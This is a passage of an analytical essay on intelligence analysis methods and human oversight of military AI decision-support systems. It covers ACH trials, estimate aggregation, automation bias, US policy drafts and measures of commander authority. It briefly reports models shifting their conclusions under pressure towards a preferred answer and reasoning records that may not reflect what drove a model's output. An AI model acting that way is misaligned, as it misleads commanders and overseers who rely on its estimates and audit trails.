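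The difference in average error could be due to chance, so the results do not show that ACH does harm. They are compatible with ACH making the probabilities anywhere from about 2 points more accurate to 11 points less accurate, which makes a large benefit on this task unlikely.

Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group judged the tribes solely on inconsistent evidence, as the method requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues consider this a better strategy than the official one because it doesn't discard relevant information. A UK Defence Intelligence manual also teaches a modified version of ACH, in which analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores. This version could rank the hypotheses differently from standard ACH given the same evidence.

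### Other tests and a wider critique

Karvetski and Mandel used messier evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Participants received a background check that used words such as "likely", along with claims from two informants with official-style reliability ratings. The cases had no right answers, so the researchers checked whether participants' probabilities were consistent with each other and with their own view of the evidence.

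ACH didn't improve consistency on any measure. When people judged two cases that differed only in surface details, their probabilities differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a gap on the edge of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to claims from informants they thought were as likely to be wrong as right. Those claims should not have affected their ratings, but had about a third of the effect of claims they considered certain. On the border, someone using ACH might count an unverifiable rumour of attack as evidence for "attack" merely because it mentions one.

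*Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (Whitesmith, 2022) examines a problem closer to anchoring, which is how the order in which people receive information affects their judgment. In an experiment based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons, the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) taught to UK intelligence staff did not clearly reduce either order effects or confirmation bias. The experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it can't rule one out. An earlier study of 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without experience as analysts, but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with.

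In 2018 Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock criticized structured techniques more generally. Biases often come in opposing pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence, so a technique that pushes everyone in one direction may correct some analysts and mislead others. Encouraging self-doubt would probably have worsened the forecasts of the underconfident Canadian analysts. Searching for reasons to reject hypotheses could lead a staff to reject a sound warning.

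Chang and colleagues also argued that agencies neglect noise, meaning variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Each extra step in a procedure can add noise. For example, two officers could fill in the mobilisation matrix differently if one takes "consistent" to mean that an attack would probably involve field hospitals and the other takes it to mean that field hospitals probably indicate an attack.

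### What defenders of the method say

Mandel and colleagues quote a 2017 review that credited ACH with "a highly credible evidence base", but they reject that verdict because the studies behind it were small and gave mixed results. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant and early supporter of ACH, compared it with less formal approaches in 2000 and found that ACH had a significant advantage. Mandel is an author of most of the critical trials described here, though not of Whitesmith's.

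Defenders can also object that the tests are artificial, because real analysts don't receive a complete list of hypotheses or exact percentages from a captive dosed with truth serum. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should do better on a neat problem than on a murky one, and that they see no reason it would help with hard cases when it doesn't help with easy ones.

That reply is convincing for the scoring steps but less so for step 1. The British analysts were given all four tribes, so the trial could not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed. That may be its main benefit for the border commander. A staff that has discussed only attack and exercise has to fill a third column, and may consider fear as an explanation for the first time. But a staff could get the same benefit by listing hypotheses without scoring them.

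Heuer also argued that the matrix makes analysis more transparent, because it leaves a record of what the analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. That would be useful on the border, where the commander could look up the informant's row and ask who the informant is. In the British trial, however, more than a third of the ACH group reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a commander who checked it would not have seen the real reasons for their judgment. A staff can avoid this by comparing the matrix with the final estimate and explaining any mismatch in writing.

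### Remedies with better support

Considering the opposite takes much less work than a matrix. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which people were less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. An officer who dismisses an exercise notice as deception could be asked whether the lack of a notice would also have seemed a sign of attack. An officer who says yes is counting both the notice and its absence as evidence for an attack. In another experiment, people gave more accurate and consistent probabilities when the question mentioned both outcomes, such as the chance of an attack as opposed to no attack.

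Training can also help if it includes practice. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single session with an interactive video game reduced bias for at least two months. The game measured players' confirmation bias, explained it with examples, and gave them personal feedback. However, a lower bias score alone does not show that an officer will estimate the chance of war more accurately.

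Forecasting tournaments provide more direct evidence on accuracy. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes how a US intelligence research agency took up the idea after a National Academy of Sciences report urged agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a short training module on probability judgment over four years of such tournaments. People who received the training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who did not, which would turn a score of 0.20 into roughly 0.18 to 0.19. The gain is small, but the training took less than an hour, and the questions were about world affairs, which are closer to the commander's problem than invented tribes. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

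The largest improvement in the British trial came from arithmetic done after the analysts had finished. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% cut their average error from 23 points to 15. For example, if an officer puts attack at 45%, exercise at 40% and fear at 30%, the total is 115%, so the staff subtracts 5 points from each. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points.

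Those figures make the analysts look somewhat more accurate than they were. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have missed by about 13.5 points, and the typical analyst still missed by more than that after the first correction. Averaging also made random numbers more accurate, because it pulls extreme values towards the middle. But the analysts' average was more accurate than giving each tribe 25%, and it ranked the tribes more accurately as more analysts were added, which did not happen with random numbers.

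Most of the reduction in error came from the first two or three people, so a small staff could use the method. Three officers would read the file and write down their probabilities before seeing the system's 70% or each other's figures. Before making their estimates, they should share any evidence that only one of them has seen. A fourth officer would then correct and average their figures. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which averaged estimates were more accurate before people used ACH than after, so there is no reason to have everyone complete an ACH matrix first.

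Larger pools can be prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Supporters have claimed that a market inside the US intelligence community produced better forecasts than traditional analysis. Mandel (2019) has recommended that agencies look closely at aggregation, but advises some scepticism about both this claim and the idea that any advantage came from the wisdom of the crowd.

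### When an AI fills in the matrix

A language model could complete the border matrix in seconds. The closest test of this task used the case of the USS Vincennes, whose crew had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an attacker or an airliner. An expert had rated by hand how consistent pairs of statements about the case were. In 2024, researchers asked ChatGPT 4 to rate the same pairs ten times each. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) reports that where the two sets of ratings differed most, the model's were more reasonable than the expert's. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) lists the four largest disagreements.

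The researchers themselves judged which ratings were more reasonable, and the model's training data may have included accounts of the disaster. Still, the model is now old, so rating cells is unlikely to be the main obstacle for current models. Good ratings would not fix the method's other faults, such as leaving out how often mobilisations lead to war.

Structured techniques have mixed effects on the models themselves. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to propose explanations worth investigating for 988 cases, including accident investigations and company accounts, with the experts' conclusions removed. In one version, the models could choose from twelve structured techniques, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and its overall rankings agreed closely with those of human experts.

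With the techniques, one model gained 88 rating points and another lost nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were a little over 360 points apart. Stronger models did not systematically gain more or less than weaker ones. Zhong and colleagues noticed that the procedure could shrink the set of candidate explanations, which defeats its purpose. The judges rated how useful the explanations were, not whether they were true. The models also combined techniques freely, so the results don't isolate the effect of ACH. Still, the results give a headquarters good reason to test its own model with and without a technique before requiring it.

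Models also seem weak at step 8, finding the observation that would distinguish between the hypotheses. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), AI agents ran experiments to diagnose what was wrong with an organism. Only 24.1% of their 6,596 experiments could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% of randomly chosen experiments. Nearly every session produced some of this evidence, but it seldom changed the agents' diagnosis. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents chose actions likely to confirm their current theory in about half of all turns, and did so less often when they started out more uncertain. An officer should therefore check whether a reconnaissance flight suggested by a model could produce a result that counts against an attack.

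A capable model can also be easy to influence. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the quickest to change their conclusions when pressed towards one answer. If the request for a matrix mentions that the commander expects an attack, the model could tilt each of fifteen ratings slightly, which could add up to a large difference in the scores without anyone seeing the tilt in a single cell.

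Another concern is that an AI-completed matrix removes the effort that makes the analyst think. In the British trial, analysts who had worked through the matrix were much better at judging which clues were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 for the other group. A staff officer who receives a finished matrix would probably remember less of the file, as did the people in Zhi and colleagues' experiment who had a chatbot throughout.

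But the analysts' better understanding of the clues did not make their probabilities more accurate, so having a machine do the ratings may not reduce accuracy much. The officer would probably understand the clues less well, though, and would have to look up the answer when the commander asks why the field hospitals matter. A finished matrix may also persuade people more than it should, because it looks like a separate check even if the system that produced the 70% also filled in the cells.

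Some tools leave the judgments to the analyst. In *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes two competing judgments about the next five years, and the software helps compare them with a collection of documents. The evaluation used example scenarios and expert feedback, which can show that a tool meets a need but not that it improves judgment.

In the border example, an officer could fill in the fifteen cells before seeing the model's ratings, then discuss only the cells where the two sets of ratings differ by 2 points or more. Software could do the work that people tend to skip, such as tracing reports back to a shared source. It could also test how easily small changes in the ratings would alter the result. Of the 24 possible one-point changes to a single rating in the example, six would eliminate attack's lead.

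A headquarters can test in an exercise whether using a matrix is worth the effort. It could give every officer the same file, with one informant's report hidden in it twice. Some officers would also get a blank matrix, others would get one completed by AI, and the rest would get only the file. The directors would then compare how many officers in each group notice the duplicate and how close their estimates come to the one the evidence supports.

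## When is a commander's approval more than a formality?

A commander might sign whatever the system proposes because the order is due in four minutes or because refusing would hurt their career. This can happen even if the headquarters states its estimates clearly, has the commander record a view before seeing the system's advice, and tests its techniques in exercises. Military rules usually make a person responsible for the decision but seldom require anyone to check whether that person could have decided otherwise.

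### Why the main US rule stops at weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The policy dates from 2012 and was last updated in 2023.

The directive deals with weapons that help find and attack a target. One U.S. Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select or engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system does not fit that description, because a person has to act on its output. The directive applies if a drone picks out a fuel truck and attacks it, but if an officer orders the strike after a separate headquarters system puts the truck at the top of a list, the directive does not cover the list.

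In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on policymakers' mistaken assumption that such systems preserve human judgment because they only shape the use of force and do not carry it out. They object that the system structures the choice before the human sees it.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the meaning of "appropriate" has also stayed unclear. There is a good argument for flexible wording. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. Under the Navy's manual, the pilot is to "remain out of the loop"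 but monitor the launch closely. The appropriate amount of direct control in that case is almost none. But the same flexibility lets a headquarters call even a glance appropriate.

### Automation bias in international texts

Kahn notes that two international texts mention automation bias. One is the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls for endorsing states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less likely to follow it blindly. The other is the "rolling text", a negotiating draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Because those talks are about weapons, the draft has the same gap as the US directive.

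Some national and allied policies are broader. Under NATO's 2021 principles, all military uses of AI should involve "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Since 2022, the UK has called for clearly defined means of human control, and Japan's defence ministry stressed in 2024 that AI only assists human judgment. An officer on the border could agree with all of these principles and still not know whether an hour with the file is enough.

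### What Congress considered in 2026

The US defence bill for 2027 could bring decision-support systems under the directive. Section 1513 of a May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy. The revised policy would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force, including systems for operational planning. It would need rules on testing, training, override mechanisms and audit trails.

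In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, calls this a "big change". The rule might still not cover part of the border problem. A commander who moves two brigades as a precaution has not used force, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the rule doesn't apply to the 70% estimate behind the move.

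Section 1512, which comes just before it, aims instead to put new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The draft keeps existing test requirements. But a 30-day forecast takes 30 days to check, so a model added on schedule would have almost no track record on questions such as whether ground forces will cross the border within a month.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. According to Liang, it would require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. Because these requirements concern what a system makes possible, a system could meet them all while its commander approved every proposal unread. The committee would also have the Pentagon's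 operational test office check how systems perform against adversaries who adapt, although the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Neither the House nor the Senate version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was law by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compare a bill the full House had passed with one that had only cleared committee in the Senate. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include protections, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Provisions can change or disappear before the two chambers agree on one text. The 2026 act, which is already law, provides for a framework to assess AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. However, users can still be inattentive even when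 a model has been assessed well.

On 16 September, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision-support systems and the "erosion of meaningful human control" among its concerns. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was a better guide to the critics' case than to how commanders work.

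### Why people approve advice they doubt

A quota can force an officer to approve advice they know is bad. Suppose a targeting cell has to approve 40 targets a day, and the system proposes 50, of which 15 are unsound. An officer who spots all 15 can reject only 10 without missing the quota, so meeting it means approving at least five unsound targets, however well the system explains its proposals.

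AI can put a strategic staff's timetables out of step. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Canter wants to automate much of the staff's routine work, but warns that uneven automation leaves interdependent teams working at very different speeds. On the border, planners with AI might finish a two-brigade plan by lunch, while intelligence officers need two days to check the informant. The plan would then reach the commander before anyone had verified the estimate behind it.

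Rank adds to the pressure. If the theatre commander has praised the system in front of the staff, a subordinate who rejects its estimate also appears to reject the theatre commander's judgment. Recording estimates in private helps only until the subordinate has to explain a decision.

Blame may matter more, because it affects officers who are alone with the screen. Suppose an officer expects four times as much blame for overruling a machine that proves right as for following one that proves wrong. After all, in the second case the officer can point to the recommendation. If *q* is the chance that the machine is right, the expected blame is 4*q* for overruling it and 1 − *q* for following it. Overruling is the safer choice for the officer's career only if

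1 − *q* > 4*q*

which means the machine must be more than 80% likely to be wrong. If both mistakes would do the mission equal harm, the officer should overrule at anything above 50%.

The pressure can also reverse. After a publicised machine error such as the false report about the Chinese ship, an officer may expect four times as much blame for wrongly following the machine as for wrongly overruling it. That officer would overrule it even at a 25% chance that it was wrong, and so reject much sound advice. A headquarters can reduce both distortions by judging decisions on what the officer knew at the time. It would also have to review some decisions that turned out well, because luck can hide an officer's habit of approving unsound plans.

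Loss of skill builds up more slowly. Rosen, Anderson-Samways and Canter all worry that people who keep deferring to AI will become worse at thinking through problems themselves. The rule for combining estimates shows how deference could reinforce itself. If the commander and the system both typically miss by 20 points, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the system's figure is 0.5. If years of deferring raise the commander's typical error to 30 points, the best weight becomes 900 / (900 + 400), or about 0.69. Relying more on the system is then the right choice, but the commander is a weaker check on it and will struggle if the enemy jams it.

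Some skills are not worth keeping, as the carrier pilots show. A headquarters can find out which skills it still has by running part of each exercise with the AI system switched off.

By the time advice reaches the commander, the staff has also filtered it. Suppose the best plan has a 90% chance of passing each of three stages: the software's ranking, the planners' shortlist and the chief of staff's edit. If the stages are independent, the plan reaches the commander only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though each stage looks careful. Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people whose different expertise provides checks and balances. Replacing several of them with one system removes some of those checks, and the commander may not notice because the final brief looks the same.

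CSET adds that a tool that seems easy to use can lead an organisation to make hasty decisions involving too few people, especially in extreme situations, when organisations tolerate more risk. The school at Minab may be an example, since no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site.

### Does the slower side lose?

The best argument against more checks is that the enemy may not have any. Suppose one side makes ten decisions a day with little review, and eight are good. The other side reviews everything and makes four decisions, of which 95% are good on average. The fast side gets 8 good decisions and 2 bad ones, and the careful side gets 3.8 and 0.2. If a good decision gains one point and a bad one costs *c* points, the fast side does better when

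8 − 2*c* > 3.8 − 0.2*c*

that is, when a bad decision costs less than about 2.3 times what a good one gains. Much of a battle may be like that. An artillery battery that moves to a slightly worse position has lost little, while one that waits for a review may be destroyed.

Even critics of current policy accept part of this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that faster decisions can give a decisive advantage against a strong opponent. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, wants Congress to oversee AI planning tools. But he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions promptly as the tools improve. A rule written for 2026 systems could still require officers to double-check much better systems in 2028.

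The calculation gives a different result for the decision to start or risk a war, because the harm from a bad decision can be far more than 2.3 times the benefit of a good one. Strategic decisions also usually allow more time. The neighbour's brigades, for example, take days to mobilise, however fast the commander's own software is.

Whether a commander's approval is more than a formality depends on how much of the available time the commander gets. Suppose an attack would come 36 hours after the first clear warning, and the brigades need 30 hours to get to the border. That leaves six hours for analysis and decision. If the staff's analysis takes five hours, the commander has one hour to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to one hour, the commander has five. A fast system can therefore strengthen the commander's authority, provided the headquarters does not use the four hours saved to demand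 an earlier order.

Moving early is also risky. The neighbour may see the brigades arrive and bring its own decision forward, and each side's speed then leaves the other less time to decide.

Nuclear warning is the main exception, because a leader may have only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's text would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that it omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. The prohibition also might not cover a system that only estimates how likely a missile warning is to be real. A leader given six minutes and an estimate of 95% would still make the final decision, but would have almost no way to question the estimate.

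### Why an override rate proves little

An oversight body might ask how often commanders overrule their systems. Suppose the headquarters on the border has two systems, one that plans fuel routes and one that warns of attacks on border posts. Each has made 500 recommendations, of which officers have overruled 2%.

| | Fuel routes | Attack warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 (2%) | 150 (30%) |
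| Overruled | 10 (2%) | 10 (2%) |
| Wrong advice accepted, at best | 0 | 140 |
| Wrong advice accepted, at worst | 10 | 150 |

The 2% override rate could be exactly right for fuel routes. For attack warnings it is alarming, because officers accepted at least 140 wrong recommendations even if every override was justified. Even for fuel routes, the rate does not show whether officers overrode the right recommendations. If all ten of their overrides fell on good routes, they accepted all ten bad ones and made twice as many mistakes as they would have by accepting every recommendation.

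A high override rate can be just as misleading as a low one, because a commander can overrule a machine and still be anchored by its figure. If a headquarters sets a target, such as overruling 10% of proposals, officers can meet it by changing minor details.

### Measuring a commander's authority

Four other measures are more informative, especially together. Most of the experiments on AI advice use some version of the third.

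| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | The staff may have studied the proposal for hours beforehand |
| Changes to proposals | Nobody ever alters a plan's aim, forces or timing | Good plans need few changes |
| Acceptance of right and wrong advice | Officers accept planted errors almost as often as sound advice | People who expect planted errors check more carefully than usual |
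| Best alternative | The commander cannot describe a second plan and what would make it the better one | The commander may recite the second entry on the system's list |

Review time is the easiest evidence of a real decision to record. A 6,000-word brief takes about 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a commander who approves it in four minutes has relied on someone else to read it. That is normal in a large headquarters, and acceptable if the reader was an officer with time to disagree. The log should therefore show how long the staff spent checking the proposal as well as how long the commander took to sign it.

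A commander's changes to an AI system's plan mean more when the commander has recorded a view before seeing the plan. Otherwise, sending one brigade instead of the recommended two looks like a correction, even if the commander had first meant to send none.

Planted errors come closest to a direct test, but exercise directors need a fair number of them. An officer who catches 8 out of 10 might have a true detection rate of about 44% to 97%. With 32 out of 40, the range narrows to about 64% to 91%. Forty invented mobilisations are too many for one general, so a headquarters would have to pool results from several officers or use smaller questions, such as whether a convoy report supports the conclusion drawn from it. Some of the errors should be omissions. The directors should also mix the errors with plenty of sound advice and score how often officers reject it, because otherwise an officer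 who rejected everything would get full marks. They should plant errors only in exercises, because someone could act on one in a live system.

The last measure is a one-minute check before the commander signs. The chief of staff asks what the commander would do if this plan were unavailable, and what new fact would make that the better choice. A commander who answers "I'd put one brigade on alert in barracks, and I'd choose that if the field hospitals turned back" has a real alternative. To catch rehearsed answers, officers who have not seen the system's list could judge in an exercise whether the alternative is workable.

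### Comparing the proposals

CSET directs its proposals mainly at commanders and their units. Commanders would decide when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use a system. Operators would train on it, those involved in lethal operations would also take examinations, and units would renew their certification regularly. Each unit would have a Responsible AI officer, modelled on existing safety officers, who would record system flaws and user mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority.

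The IAPS memo recommends that the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems, name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and require legal reviews. It also recommends purchasing standards, training that includes commanders, and more research on security and reliability.

Its most demanding proposal is that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. If a system proposes 1,000 targets, and each gets ten minutes at three stages, the reviews take 500 hours, or a ten-hour day for 50 officers. An armed force could do that, but it would have to find the officers or accept fewer targets. Otherwise, the review would become a formality. Making a named person accountable has a similar problem. It encourages care only if that person has the time and standing to refuse,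 and otherwise it mostly settles in advance who will take the blame.

The memo would also preserve the model's written reasoning for auditors. The records would help an investigator establish what the system produced and when, but written reasoning does not always include everything that influenced a model's answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways seem aware of this, since they want the Pentagon to buy systems whose reasoning records are faithful and whose suppliers disclose any limits.

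Academic critics trust the human approver less. Kahn, who also worked on the aircraft experiments with civilians and cadets, argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the workload of someone already under stress. Kahn wants armed forces to test the people and the machine together, and to rely on training, procedures and doctrine. Other academics who study decisions to go to war doubt that training is enough, and want institutions to make questioning the machine's recommendation a routine duty. An officer who objected as part of the job would risk less than one who volunteered an objection. But colleagues learn to discount objections they know are compulsory, as they do with any devil's advocate.

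CSET's proposals are the most useful for the commander on the border, because a unit can adopt many of them without waiting for Congress, and the IAPS memo's accountability rules are mostly about targets. Certification should also lapse when the model changes, since a unit that qualified on one version in March may be using another by May. It should include the commander too, because CSET's examinations are for people with a role in operating the system, and a general who hears the system's estimates only through the staff might never take one. Nobody in the general's own headquarters is in a position to require the test, so the next headquarters up would have to run it.
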